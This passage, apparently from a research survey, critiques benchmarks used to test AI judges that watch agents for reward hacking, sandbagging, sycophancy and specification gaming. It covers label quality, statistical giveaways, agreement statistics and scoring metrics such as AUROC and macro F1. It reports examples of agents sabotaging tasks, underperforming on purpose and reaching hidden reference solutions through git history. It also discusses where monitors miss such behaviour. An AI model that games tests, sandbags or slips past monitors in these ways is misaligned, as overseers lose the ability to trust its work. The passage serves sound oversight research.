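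The filter is strictest for the 481 sycophancy pairs, where the cue must have turned a model's right answer into a wrong one. Both answers come from the same model, which rules out differences in style between models, but only the misbehaving answer was given with the cue, which may give it away. If the judge sees each answer with its original prompt, searching the prompts for phrases such as "I'm certain that the answer" would pick out many of the misbehaving answers. Other cues, such as fake security alerts that reveal a supposed answer, would be even easier to spot. If the judge instead sees the cue beside both answers, any answer that discusses the cue must be the misbehaving one. Yang and colleagues do not specify which arrangement they used.

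The filter also makes every benign answer correct and every misbehaving answer wrong, so a judge could tell them apart by solving the problem itself, without detecting sycophancy. The filter removes the natural hard negatives, which are honest mistakes the model makes without pressure from the user. The pairs therefore can't be used to test whether a judge distinguishes giving in to the user from being wrong. Adding honest mistakes as benign examples would make that possible.

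The 438 specification gaming pairs avoid the problem with the cue because both responses in a pair answer the same request, which contains the cue. But the pairing rule doesn't require both responses to come from the same model, so one of the three models that wrote them could appear more often on the misbehaving side.

All 169 transcripts in HackBench, as Li and colleagues describe it, contain at least one hack, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms on clean runs. Its negatives are the innocent commands inside the transcripts, which make up 59,156 of the 60,468 commands. A judge loses marks for naming an innocent command, but not for assuming that every run contains a hack. A judge that made this assumption and always named the most suspicious command would raise an alarm on every clean run in ordinary use.

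Li and colleagues could probably fix this with little new work. They injected hacks into runs they took to be honest, so the unedited originals would very closely match the 128 injected transcripts. But a judge might then learn to detect the editing instead of the hack. To prevent that, they could have GLM-5.2, which injected the hacks, also insert harmless commands into the originals and update the later outputs in the same way.

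MALT's negatives are all real runs. People reviewed 1,014 of them, and METR presumes the other 8,229 are benign. METR reports its judges' results on the reviewed runs. It did not pair these with the misbehaving runs, so it may be possible to tell the two groups apart by task or agent. METR worked hardest to remove a giveaway that came from its own instructions.

### How METR edited the reasoning traces

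METR had to edit out remarks in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned its instructions to misbehave. Real saboteurs would have no such instructions to mention, so if these remarks were left in, a judge could score well on MALT by noticing them and then fail elsewhere.

METR prompted another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to edit each reasoning trace so that the agent sounded as if it were acting on its own initiative. The model was to change only the passages that revealed an instruction. In one trace, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task", and the plan that followed, to make a subtle error in decoding a password, stayed exactly the same. If a trace contained nothing to change, the model had to return it as it was.

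Every trace went through the editor, including those from agents that had not been told to misbehave. A model that copies out a long text may tidy the punctuation or drop a line, so editing only the elicited runs could have created a new giveaway. Editing every trace spreads these unintended changes over both groups.

METR then checked a hundred runs by hand and found no incorrect edits, which it defined as any change to an unprompted run or a change to the wrong phrase in a prompted one.

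That is reassuring about widespread errors, but a sample of 100 can miss uncommon ones. If a share p of all runs contained an incorrect edit, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3%. That would be about 130 of the 4,426 MALT runs that have reasoning traces. METR's definition also covers edits that the model made wrongly, but not explicitly cases where the model overlooked a mention of instructions.

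A larger difficulty is that the two groups still differ after correct edits. An editor that works exactly as intended changes only the elicited traces, so only those contain phrases written by Claude Sonnet 4. A trace can also reveal the agent's instructions without mentioning them. In one excerpt that METR published, the agent asks whether its task concerns cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or advanced AI research, and answers yes or no to each. The agent never says that anyone gave it this list, but it is hard to see why else it would run through it. A person checking whether the edits are precise could approve this trace, and a judge could still learn to treat such checklists as a sign of sandbagging.

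Reading is a poor way to find statistical giveaways. A reviewer would probably not notice that a common word appeared twice as often in one group as in the other, but a simple program would find it immediately.

### Testing with part of the input

Researchers found a similar problem in natural language inference, where a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. In principle, the hypothesis alone isn't enough to answer. But when Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the hypotheses in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), it labelled about 67% of a leading dataset correctly, compared with about a third for guessing. The people who wrote the hypotheses had habits the classifier could exploit, such as using words like "nobody" in contradictions.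 More sophisticated models did markedly worse on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, which suggests that some of their apparent skill came from exploiting these writing habits.

Benchmark makers could test judges' benchmarks in the same way. They would train a simple classifier on a part of each transcript that shouldn't settle the verdict, such as the task instruction, the messages before the misbehaviour starts, or just the length. They would use some of the labelled examples for training and see how well the classifier predicts the labels of the rest. All transcripts from one task should be used either for training or for testing, or the classifier may succeed by remembering tasks. If the classifier clearly beats guessing, the part contains information about the label that it arguably shouldn't.

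None of the four teams reports such a test in the main account of its benchmark. But METR published counts of its runs by label, agent and whether they had a reasoning trace, which are enough to do a crude version of the test without transcripts.

| Group of runs in MALT | Runs | No reasoning trace | From Claude 3.7 Sonnet | From Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 98 | 53 | 0 | 27 |
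| Elicited sandbagging | 1,505 | 0 | 1,505 | 0 |
| Reviewed benign | 1,014 | 2 | 0 | 988 |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | 6,408 | 1,801 | 4 |

A rule that flags every run without a reasoning trace would catch 53 of the 98 reward hacking runs (54%), with a false alarm rate of 0.2% on the reviewed benign runs, even though it does not look for cheating. It works because many of the reward hacking runs came from OpenAI's o3, for which MALT has no reasoning traces, while nearly all the reviewed benign runs came from two Claude models whose traces METR could record.

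The elicited sandbagging is even easier to separate. Even if the traces had been edited perfectly, a classifier that recognised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's writing style would catch all 1,505 runs with no false alarms on the reviewed set.

Users of MALT can reduce both problems by choosing which runs to compare. They can compare the 27 reward-hacking runs by Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with the 988 benign runs by the same two models, although 27 is a small number. For sandbagging, they can use the 1,801 presumed benign runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although some of the labels will be wrong.

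A successful partial-input classifier does not prove that a judge's score is inflated. Some of the patterns it finds may also hold outside the benchmark, since some models may cheat more than others and cheating may be more common on some tasks. A judge that works from a prompt alone has also never seen the benchmark's labels, so it cannot have learned from them that a missing trace means cheating. Inflated scores are a greater risk for judges trained on similar data. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on examples of insecure code. On the matching part of their benchmark, its miss rate fell from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%. On specification gaming in code, it missed 86%. The model may have learned to recognise security flaws, which would help little in spotting an agent that games a test, or it may have learned some quirk of the synthetic programs.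 A partial-input test could help to tell which.

A classifier's failure to find giveaways is also weak evidence that there are none, particularly on a benchmark as small as TRACE, because a better classifier or more examples might have found some. To learn whether a particular judge relies on a suspected giveaway, testers can change only that feature and see whether the verdicts change. METR did something similar when it told judges looking for sandbagging which model the agent was, and found no difference in their performance. This suggests that the name mattered little to judges that were only prompted, but a judge trained on MALT's labels could have learned that one name always goes with sandbagging.

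## How labels are checked

A wrong label makes a judge's correct verdict look like a mistake. Even for synthetic examples, somebody has to check what each transcript contains, because models don't always produce what a prompt describes. The four main benchmarks differ in who checks the labels and in what happens when two checkers disagree.

### Four review procedures

For TRACE, Deshpande and colleagues hired three software engineers who use coding agents in their daily work. Each had a relevant degree and at least two years in industry, and earned $20 an hour. The engineers worked independently and recorded whether each transcript contained a reward hack, which types it contained, how realistic it was, and how hard it was to judge. They accepted about 81% of the transcripts, so they must have reviewed roughly 640 to get the final 517. The researchers also removed transcripts on which the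 reviewers strongly disagreed.

The realism score combines four ratings from 1 to 3: whether a real agent could behave this way, whether the hack is believable, whether the conversation develops naturally, and whether the hack is neither blatant nor implausibly well hidden. The average was 2.96 out of 3. But reviewers knew from the instructions that they were evaluating "synthetic reward hack trajectories", so the score doesn't show that they would have mistaken the transcripts for real ones. Mixing in some real transcripts and asking reviewers to identify them would have tested that. Difficulty averaged 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means a few minutes of reading and 3 means about fifteen, so a typical hack did not take an experienced engineer long to find.

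In AutoMonitor-Bench, the amount of checking depends on the category. The sycophancy labels follow from an answer key, so they are as reliable as the key. For specification gaming, two people independently reviewed each response and labelled it as gaming only if both thought the model was pursuing apparent success while violating the real intent of the task. Yang and colleagues call these reviewers "domain experts" in the main text, but describe them in an appendix as two PhD students with training in psychology and data science. The questions include doctors' dilemmas, workplace safety law and digital forensics, so for much of the material the students probably relied more on the accepted answers than on their own expertise.

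Requiring both reviewers to agree keeps doubtful cases out of the misbehaving group. If each reviewer recognises 90% of real gaming and mistakes 10% of other responses for gaming, and their errors are independent, both will endorse 81% of the real cases but only 1% of the others. The rule excludes the remaining 19% of real cases, which are probably the subtler ones. The students also worked from shared guidelines and went through a calibration step, which should make each of them more accurate but may also lead them to make the same mistakes. In that case, both would endorse more than 1% of the responses that aren't gaming.

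In the conversation pairs on safety, the labels are based on which of two replies earlier annotators preferred. These preferences are only relative, so both replies in a pair might be harmful, or both acceptable. This makes some results hard to interpret. For example, DeepSeek-V3 flagged 47% of the benign samples in the safety category when given the simplest prompt. It may be oversensitive, or some of those samples may deserve to be flagged.

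For MALT, contractors and METR staff reviewed all 1,676 runs with misbehaviour and 1,014 benign ones, 2,690 in total. The elicited runs needed checking because a model told to sandbag may not do so. In one reasoning trace published by METR, the agent notes that it should refuse cybersecurity tasks, decides that the credentials are probably fictitious, and hands over the password. Labelling that run from its instruction alone would have wrongly marked it as a refusal.

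HackBench relies on people least. At a typical reading speed of about 1,200 characters a minute, its median transcript would take around 15 hours to read. Li and colleagues therefore had two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, check every injected transcript to see whether the inserted commands really were reward hacking and whether the later outputs were consistent with them. People labelled only the injected cases where the two models disagreed, but they audited the natural hacks themselves.

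This division of labour works well if the auditors make different mistakes. When both make the same mistake, nobody looks at the case. Let e be each auditor's error rate and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then

share where both are wrong = e² + ρe(1 − e)

share where they disagree = 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

With e = 10% and independent errors, people would review 18% of the cases, and 1% would keep a wrong label without review. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, people would review only 9%, and 5.5% would keep a wrong label, or about seven of HackBench's 128 injected transcripts. So a low disagreement rate between the auditors could mean either that both are accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

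Results from TRACE suggest that AI judges may well share blind spots. Its three best judges agreed with one another on 90.9% of verdicts, although all three did poorly against the human labels. HackBench's auditors had an easier task, because they checked particular commands instead of searching for a hack. But both auditors are also among the judges that HackBench tests. Having a person read a random sample of the cases where they agreed would give a much better idea of how many errors remain.

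HackBench also needs correct labels for the commands that were already in the original runs. If one of these was a hack that everyone had missed, a judge that flagged it would lose marks because the command was labelled innocent. As Li and colleagues describe it, the audit of the injected commands was not designed to find such cases.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers can agree fairly often without recognising anything. If each flags half of the transcripts at random, they will agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for this:

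κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Deshpande and colleagues report κ = 0.776 for whether a TRACE transcript contains a hack. About 52% of the final transcripts do, which puts chance agreement near 0.5. Rearranging the formula gives

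p_o = p_e + κ(1 − p_e) = 0.5 + 0.776 × 0.5 ≈ 0.89

so the reviewers agreed on about 89% of transcripts and disagreed on about one in nine. That is good agreement for a task like this, though it's worth remembering when a judge's score is within a few points of another's. The exact figure depends on the mix of transcripts the reviewers saw, which included some that they later rejected.

The paper reports a second value, 0.82, in two places. In the table of metrics, it measures agreement on the type of hack. In the text, it follows the 81% acceptance rate and seems to describe the review as a whole. It would be wrong to quote it as the agreement on whether a hack is present.

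The reviewers' kappa was higher for the type of hack than for whether there was one. This may be because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is much lower when there are many types to choose from. If chance agreement on type were 10%, a kappa of 0.82 would correspond to raw agreement of about 84%, which is lower than the 89% for the simpler question. Many transcripts have several types of hack, and the researchers don't specify whether reviewers had to match on all of them.

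Cohen's kappa is defined for two reviewers, and TRACE had three. The appendix on the human evaluation describes the rating scales but not how the researchers handled this. They may have averaged the values for the three pairs, which can hide one reviewer's disagreement with the other two. For example, pairwise values of 0.90, 0.71 and 0.71 average about 0.77, close to the published figure, even though two of the reviewers agreed much more with each other than with the third.

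Kappa can also be low when reviewers agree on nearly everything. An example comes from *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a study of "unearned passes", in which an agent passes a benchmark's automatic check without demonstrating the ability the task is meant to test. The researchers used language models to sort 3,810 passing runs into legitimate passes, unearned passes and violations. A violation is an unearned pass with evidence that the agent knowingly exploited or misled the evaluation in a way that bore on its grade.

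To check the models' verdicts, two of the paper's authors independently labelled 39 runs. On whether a pass was legitimate or unearned, they agreed in 34 cases, or 87.2%. That is nearly the same raw agreement as in TRACE, but kappa was only 0.25. Solving the formula for chance agreement gives

p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.872 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.83

which is very high, and means that both authors were giving almost every case the same label.

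The published figures are enough to work out which label it was. One author was consistently harsher, so all five disagreements were passes that this author called unearned and the other called legitimate. For kappa to be 0.25, the 34 agreements must have split 33 to 1. When the authors also had to identify the violations, they disagreed on three more cases, which was possible only where both had called the pass unearned, so the 33 must be the unearned passes. The more lenient author therefore called six passes legitimate, and the harsher one accepted only one of them.

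Luo and colleagues also report an adjusted kappa of 0.74, which fixes chance agreement at 0.5 regardless of how common each label is. This version gives more weight to the two authors' agreement on 87% of cases. Unlike the low ordinary kappa, it doesn't show that they hardly agreed on what a legitimate pass looks like, at least in this small sample. When they used all three labels, raw agreement fell to 79.5% while ordinary kappa rose to 0.54, because the cases were spread more evenly across the labels.

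### When disputed cases drop out

Luo and colleagues compared their judge with the authors on the 31 cases where both authors had given the same three-way label, and the judge matched them on all 31. The counts above imply that 30 of these cases were unearned passes or violations and only one was legitimate. The comparison therefore shows that the judge could recognise unearned passes that both authors recognised, but it provides very little evidence about false alarms.

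The count excluded the eight cases on which the two authors disagreed. The judge could have matched at most one author on each of these, so its average agreement with the two authors across all 39 cases must be between 79% and 90%. Even the lower figure equals the authors' agreement with each other, so the judge may well be as good as either of them. That would be useful, but it is a more modest claim than a perfect match.

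The sample is also small. A judge with a true agreement rate of 91% would have about a 5% chance of matching all 31 cases. SWE-Misbehavior compared judges with three annotators on 200 instances. A perfect match on that many would be much stronger evidence, because even a judge with a true rate of 98.5% would have only about a 5% chance of achieving it.

Reviewers filtered TRACE in a similar way before anyone tested a judge on it. Deshpande and colleagues report that the reviewers rejected more transcripts in the subjective categories, such as runtime manipulation (changing the state of a running program to influence its tests) and complexity gaming (deliberately inefficient solutions). The final benchmark therefore contains fewer of the hacks that are hardest to judge, and some of those that remain seem ambiguous. When the researchers ran the same judges three times, the verdicts agreed every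 time for hacks that target particular test cases, but only 57.1% of the time for runtime manipulation.

How much the filter raises a judge's score depends on how the judge would have done on the rejected transcripts. If it gets 90% of the accepted ones right and would have got 50% of the rejected ones, its accuracy over both is

0.81 × 0.90 + 0.19 × 0.50 ≈ 0.82

This probably overstates the effect, since reviewers rejected some transcripts for being unrealistic, and a judge would not encounter those in ordinary use. AutoMonitor-Bench's rule that both reviewers must agree has a similar effect, because it keeps only the misbehaving examples that two people found clear.

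There are good reasons to leave disputed cases out. If two careful reviewers can't agree on a transcript, marking a judge wrong for agreeing with one of them mostly adds noise. A benchmark full of borderline cases would also reward judges for sharing its makers' tastes. But a deployed judge has to return a verdict on every transcript it reads, including those the reviewers would have disagreed about.

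Benchmark makers could publish the cases reviewers disagree on as a separate set, with each reviewer's vote, instead of counting them as usual or deleting them. Users could then check whether a judge is less confident on these cases, and whether its verdicts tend to match those of the harsher or the more lenient reviewers. This would take almost no extra work, because the reviewers have already read the transcripts.

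### Misbehaviour among the benign examples

Reviewers can only dispute the label on a case they have read, and they have not read the 8,229 presumed benign runs in MALT. METR estimates that 6% of these runs are mislabelled.

An error rate of 6% sounds tolerable, but it can completely distort a false alarm rate. Let ε be the share of "benign" examples that really contain misbehaviour, f the judge's true false alarm rate, and d the share of misbehaviour that it catches. The benchmark will record a false alarm rate of

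F = (1 − ε)f + εd

Take a very good judge that wrongly flags 1% of benign runs and catches 87% of misbehaviour. With ε = 6%,

F = 0.94 × 0.01 + 0.06 × 0.87 ≈ 0.062

The judge appears to have a false alarm rate of 6.2%, about six times its true rate, because about 85% of its apparent false alarms are correct detections.

The same error can also rank judges in the wrong order. A judge with the same true false alarm rate that catches only half of the misbehaviour would appear to have a false alarm rate of 3.9%, so it would look better than the first judge on the benign examples alone. The effect is largest for judges with few real false alarms, which are the ones developers most want, because the error accounts for most of their apparent false alarms.

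These figures assume that the judge catches mislabelled misbehaviour as often as any other kind. It probably catches less, since METR's searches had already missed these runs. If it caught only 30% of them, the recorded rate would be 2.7%. Giving up early is also not reward hacking, so for a judge that looks only for reward hacking, the relevant ε is below 6%.

The problem doesn't affect METR's own results, because they cover only the reviewed runs, but it can affect others who use the dataset. For example, if the 6% estimate applies to the 1,801 Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs presumed benign, about 108 of them are mislabelled.

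Correcting the recorded false alarm rate with the formula is unreliable because the result depends heavily on the share of labels that are wrong, which nobody knows precisely. Suppose a judge has a recorded false alarm rate of 6.2% and catches 87% of misbehaviour. Its true false alarm rate is about 2.8% if 4% of the labels are wrong, but about 0.1% if 7% are wrong.

It would be better to have people read the transcripts that the judge flags. In the 6.2% example, a judge run on all 8,229 transcripts would flag about 510, of which 430 would contain real misbehaviour. Reading 510 transcripts is a lot of work, but much less than reading all of them, and each correction improves the dataset.

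This kind of review is itself biased, though, because it corrects only the labels that one judge disagreed with. That judge's apparent false alarms disappear, while other judges' remain. Reviewers who see the judge's explanation may also be persuaded by it. Combining flags from several judges, hiding the explanations, and including some runs that no judge flagged would help with both problems. The unflagged runs would also provide an estimate of the errors that all the judges missed.

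Benign examples mislabelled as misbehaving are easier to limit, because there are usually fewer examples with that label and makers tend to check them more carefully. These errors make a judge seem to miss more misbehaviour than it does. If 5% of the "misbehaving" examples are actually benign, a judge that misses 10% of misbehaviour and rarely raises false alarms will appear to miss about 14%.

### Labels produced by the environment

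Some test environments can produce labels without anyone interpreting a transcript. Luo and colleagues point to hack-verifiable environments, which have built-in instruments that can determine whether an agent exploited them. Such an environment might contain a file of answers that the task doesn't require, keep a record of every program that opens it, and take the label from that record.

ImpossibleBench, which Luo and colleagues also cite, alters tasks so that the written specification and the tests contradict each other. No honest solution can pass, so any agent that passes must have exploited the tests. Reviewers don't need to debate whether the agent was gaming the task or had misunderstood it, at least as far as the outcome is concerned.

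Labels like these take little work to produce, and different people running the same environment will get the same answer. A developer testing judges could therefore generate thousands of labelled transcripts and avoid most of the disagreements described above. Luo and colleagues agree that such designs give cleaner labels, but object that the method needs a purpose-built environment, so it doesn't directly help with the varied benchmarks that developers already use.

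The instruments also detect only the hacks their makers planned for. If an agent ignores the planted answer file and edits the scoring program instead, the record of file openings won't show the hack, and the transcript will be labelled benign. A judge that flags the edit will then be scored as having raised a false alarm. In ImpossibleBench, a pass is good evidence of cheating, but a failure might come from an honest agent or from one that tried unsuccessfully to cheat.

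Luo and colleagues' repairs to existing benchmarks show how easily benchmark makers can overlook a route to the answers. Many of the violations they found involved agents getting at reference solutions, especially through git history, the record of earlier versions of a project's files. In their case studies, a patch could block the exact steps an agent had taken but leave the same protected information reachable by another route. Replaying the old exploit suggested that the patch had worked, so the researchers concluded that they also had to run new agents on the repaired task and examine how those agents passed. An instrument that monitors only one route to the answers would have the same weakness and would mislabel each hack it missed.

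A complete record of what an agent did may not show whether it misbehaved. An agent that prints every file in a directory might open the answers by accident and never use them. Whether that counts as misbehaviour depends on what the benchmark is testing for, and someone has to decide it in advance. The benchmark's makers can write a precise rule for a hack they planted, such as requiring that the submitted answer match the planted one. For other hacks, they still need reviewers to read the transcript and, as in BenchShield, the scorer's code and the record of the outcome.

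## How detection is scored

To score a judge, researchers sort its verdicts into four kinds. Flagging misbehaviour is a true positive (TP), and missing it is a false negative (FN). Flagging a benign transcript is a false positive (FP), and passing one is a true negative (TN). Researchers combine these four counts in different ways, so the same judge can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

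Suppose a judge reads 100 transcripts that contain misbehaviour and 400 that don't, and flags 80 of the first group and 40 of the second. The common measures are then as follows.

| Measure | Formula | In the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 20% | How much misbehaviour gets past the judge? |
| Recall, or catch rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | How much misbehaviour does the judge catch? |
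| False alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | How much benign work does the judge flag? |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 67% | How often is a flag correct? |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 73% | Are precision and recall both high? |
| Macro F1 | Average of the F1 for misbehaviour and the F1 for benign behaviour | 83% | Does the judge recognise both kinds of transcript? |

The miss rate uses only transcripts that contain misbehaviour, and the false alarm rate uses only those that don't. Precision uses both, so it also depends on the proportion of transcripts in the benchmark that contain misbehaviour.

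F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A judge with perfect precision and 10% recall has an ordinary average of 55% but an F1 of only 18%. F1 leaves out true negatives. Macro F1 includes them by averaging two F1 scores, one with misbehaviour as the positive class and one with benign behaviour.

### Misses and false alarms in AutoMonitor-Bench

In January 2026 Yang and colleagues reported both the miss rate and the false alarm rate for 22 judges, 12 proprietary and 10 open-source. They mostly chose models costing less than $10 per million output tokens, because developers would have to run a judge constantly. Miss rates ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.7. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash had low miss rates but raised moderately more false alarms. GPT-oss-120b and Grok-4-Fast rarely flagged benign responses, while the 8B and 70B versions of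 Llama 3.1 flagged a great many.

Across the 22 judges, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.54, which the researchers describe as a systematic trade-off. If the judges were equally skilled and differed only in how readily they flagged, the correlation would probably be much closer to −1. If they differed only in skill, the weaker ones would make more errors of both kinds and the correlation would be positive. The actual value suggests that they differed in both respects, so a developer can sometimes choose a judge that makes fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast were among the few with a good balance, and many of the others did worse on both rates than at least one other judge.

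The balance between misses and false alarms also depended on the type of misbehaviour. Judges missed safety violations least often. They missed many cases of sycophancy but raised few false alarms about it. For specification gaming, both rates were moderate but varied widely between judges.

Training can also push a judge towards one kind of error. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on examples of sycophancy, its miss rate became low in almost every category they tested, but its false alarm rate rose to between 64% and 93%.

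Both rates also depend on whether failed attempts count as misbehaviour, so *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports results twice, once counting all attempted exploits as positives and once counting only the successful ones.

### The macro F1 behind TRACE's "Detection Rate"

The headline result of TRACE is easy to mistake for recall, the share of all hacks that a judge detects. Deshpande and colleagues report that the best judge, GPT-5.2, had a Detection Rate of 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it compared them in groups. Their introduction describes the 63% as this share, but their metrics section defines the Detection Rate as the macro F1 of the judge's yes-or-no verdicts. The abstract of the version at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, still calls both figures detection rates.

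The difference matters because a judge can get a respectable macro F1 without catching anything. On TRACE's 268 hacked and 249 benign transcripts, a judge that calls everything benign has an F1 of 0 on the hacked ones. On the benign ones its F1 is

(2 × 249) / (2 × 249 + 268) ≈ 0.65

so its macro F1 is about 33%. A judge that tosses a coin gets about half of each kind right and scores about 50%. A judge that catches one hack in ten and never raises a false alarm has an F1 of 0.18 on the hacked transcripts and 0.67 on the benign ones, for a macro F1 of about 43%.

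GPT-5.2's 45% is therefore below the score of a coin toss, at least if the run used TRACE's own mix of transcripts. The baselines change a good deal with the mix. Deshpande and colleagues ran experiments with 25%, 50% and 90% benign transcripts, and they do not say which of these mixes, if any, the 45% comes from.

| Judge | 25% benign | 48% benign (all of TRACE) | 90% benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything benign | 20% | 33% | 47% |
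| Flags everything | 43% | 34% | 9% |
| Tosses a coin | 47% | 50% | 40% |
| Catches one hack in ten, no false alarms | 30% | 43% | 57% |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 37% on single transcripts, and the researchers found that it had a precision of 1, meaning that it never raised a false alarm. If both figures come from the same run, that run must have had a share of benign transcripts lower than 90%, because at 90% a judge with no false alarms scores at least 47% however many hacks it misses. For both of the lower shares, and for TRACE's own mix, a coin toss scores higher than 45%.

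GPT-5.2's verdicts may still have been useful. The judge in the table that catches one hack in ten also scores below the coin toss on the full benchmark, but it raises no false alarms, so every transcript it flags is worth reading, while the coin's flags carry no information. If GPT-5.2 also raised no false alarms, a score of 45% on the full benchmark would mean that it caught about 12% of the hacks. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.5 caught at most about 4%.

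The 63% is just as ambiguous. On TRACE's mix of hacked and clean examples, a judge would get a macro F1 of about 63% if it caught 35% of hacks with no false alarms, 63% with a false alarm rate of 37%, or 90% with a false alarm rate of 60%. A developer would use these three judges very differently. Publishing the miss rate and the false alarm rate beside the macro F1 would let readers distinguish them.

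### Ranking transcripts by suspicion

Many judges score how suspicious a transcript is instead of answering yes or no. In METR's tests on MALT, the judge gave each transcript a score from 0 to 10. Someone then has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more misbehaviour but also raises more false alarms. The judge's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom.

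The area under this curve (AUROC, or AUC) summarises every threshold in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen misbehaving example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

where s⁺ is the score of the misbehaving example and s⁻ that of the benign one. A judge that scores at random gets 0.5, and one that puts every misbehaving transcript above every benign one gets 1.

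In October 2025, METR reported that the best areas under the curve were 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. GPT-5 was the strongest judge overall. METR used the same prompt for all the judges and did not refine it, and suspects this is why the Claude models did rather poorly.

Two judges with the same area under the ROC curve can perform very differently at the threshold a developer would use. Suppose judge A scores 80% of misbehaving transcripts above every benign one, but scores the other 20% no differently from benign transcripts. Judge B scores all misbehaving transcripts above 80% of the benign ones, but no differently from the remaining 20%. Both have an area of 0.90. If the developer can tolerate a false alarm rate of 5%, judge A catches 81% of misbehaving transcripts and judge B catches 25%.

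For this reason METR also gives the catch rate at a fixed false alarm rate. It chose 5% because that is roughly the share of runs its staff have time to review during an evaluation. At this rate, its best judges caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. The catch rate shows how much misbehaviour a team would find with the reviewing time it has. A team with less time would need a stricter threshold, and METR says that judges still have significant room for improvement when very few false alarms are acceptable.

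Fixing the false alarm rate works less well when judges use only a few scores. METR found that its judges rarely gave anything between 0 and 10. Suppose a judge gives 10 to 2% of benign transcripts and 0 to the rest. The only thresholds available produce false alarm rates of 2% and 100%, so there is no setting at 5%. For a judge with only two scores, the area also reduces to

AUROC = (1 + catch rate − false alarm rate) / 2

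which contains no more information than the two rates. METR tried asking for several yes-or-no votes and using the share of yes votes as the score, which would give finer gradations. In early tests this was expensive and did not do meaningfully better than a single score.

#### Newer results on MALT and TRACE

In October 2026 Quan and colleagues tested five inexpensive judges on MALT and TRACE together. The areas ranged from 0.79 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.90 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compared with up to 0.98 on the experiment's four other datasets. They report the two datasets separately for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 0.88 on MALT and 0.72 on TRACE.

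The MALT results look worse than METR's 0.96, but the two tests differ in other ways besides their judges. Quan and colleagues left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens and counted sabotage as reward hacking, whereas METR tested for sandbagging separately, with its own prompt.

On TRACE, by contrast, the newer results are better than GPT-5.2's 45% would suggest. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gave the correct verdict on 82.5% of a combined set of 419 transcripts from MALT and all 517 from TRACE. Even if it made no mistakes on MALT, it was right on at least 68% of TRACE. Accuracy and macro F1 are different measures, but on a set this evenly split a coin toss scores about 50% on either, so an inexpensive judge reading single transcripts can do clearly better than chance on TRACE. The difference between the results may be partly due to the prompt that Deshpande and colleagues published, which asks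 the judge to compare several transcripts and find the outliers, and so doesn't suit a judge that is given only one.

#### Thresholds, pooling and probabilities

Quan and colleagues used the same threshold, 50 out of 100, for every judge. GPT-5 Nano had a false alarm rate of 35% at this threshold, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Some of this difference arises because GPT-5 Nano gives higher scores to everything, though it also ranked transcripts less well. Raising its threshold would reduce false alarms, but the judge would miss more misbehaviour.

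Judges can also give higher scores to everything from one dataset. This distorts an area computed on several datasets pooled together, because pooling compares misbehaving examples from one dataset with benign examples from another. GPT-5 Nano's area was 0.82 pooled but averaged 0.86 when Quan and colleagues computed it within each dataset, while Qwen 3.5 Flash's was 0.96 pooled and averaged 0.94.

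*hacktrace* (2026), a study of how to detect reward hacking while a model writes code, takes this further by making comparisons only within the same programming problem:

AUC_within = (1/|P|) Σₚ [ Σ φ(s⁺ − s⁻) / (nₚ⁺ · nₚ⁻) ]

P is the set of problems that have both hacked and honest attempts, and nₚ⁺ and nₚ⁻ are the numbers of hacked and honest attempts at problem p. The inner sum runs over every pair of one hacked and one honest attempt at that problem. The function φ is 1 if the hacked attempt has the higher score, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. Because the measure only compares attempts at the same problem, a judge can't do better by giving higher scores to every attempt at problems where cheating is common. The drawback is that problems without both kinds of attempt drop out, which left 239 of the study's 315 test problems.

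Because the area depends only on the order of the scores, a judge can rank transcripts well and still be badly wrong about how likely misbehaviour is. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on all but one of their datasets at a time and tested it on the one left out. Its average area improved from 0.86 to 0.90, but its log loss worsened from 0.55 to 1.37. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the correct label, averaged over the examples. A judge that always answered "50%" would have a log loss of 0.69. The fine-tuned model had become more confident in some of its mistakes, which log loss penalises heavily. Such overconfidence is a serious problem for a team that treats a score of 90 as a 90% chance of cheating, but matters little if the scores are only used to decide which transcripts to read first.

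### Naming the hack

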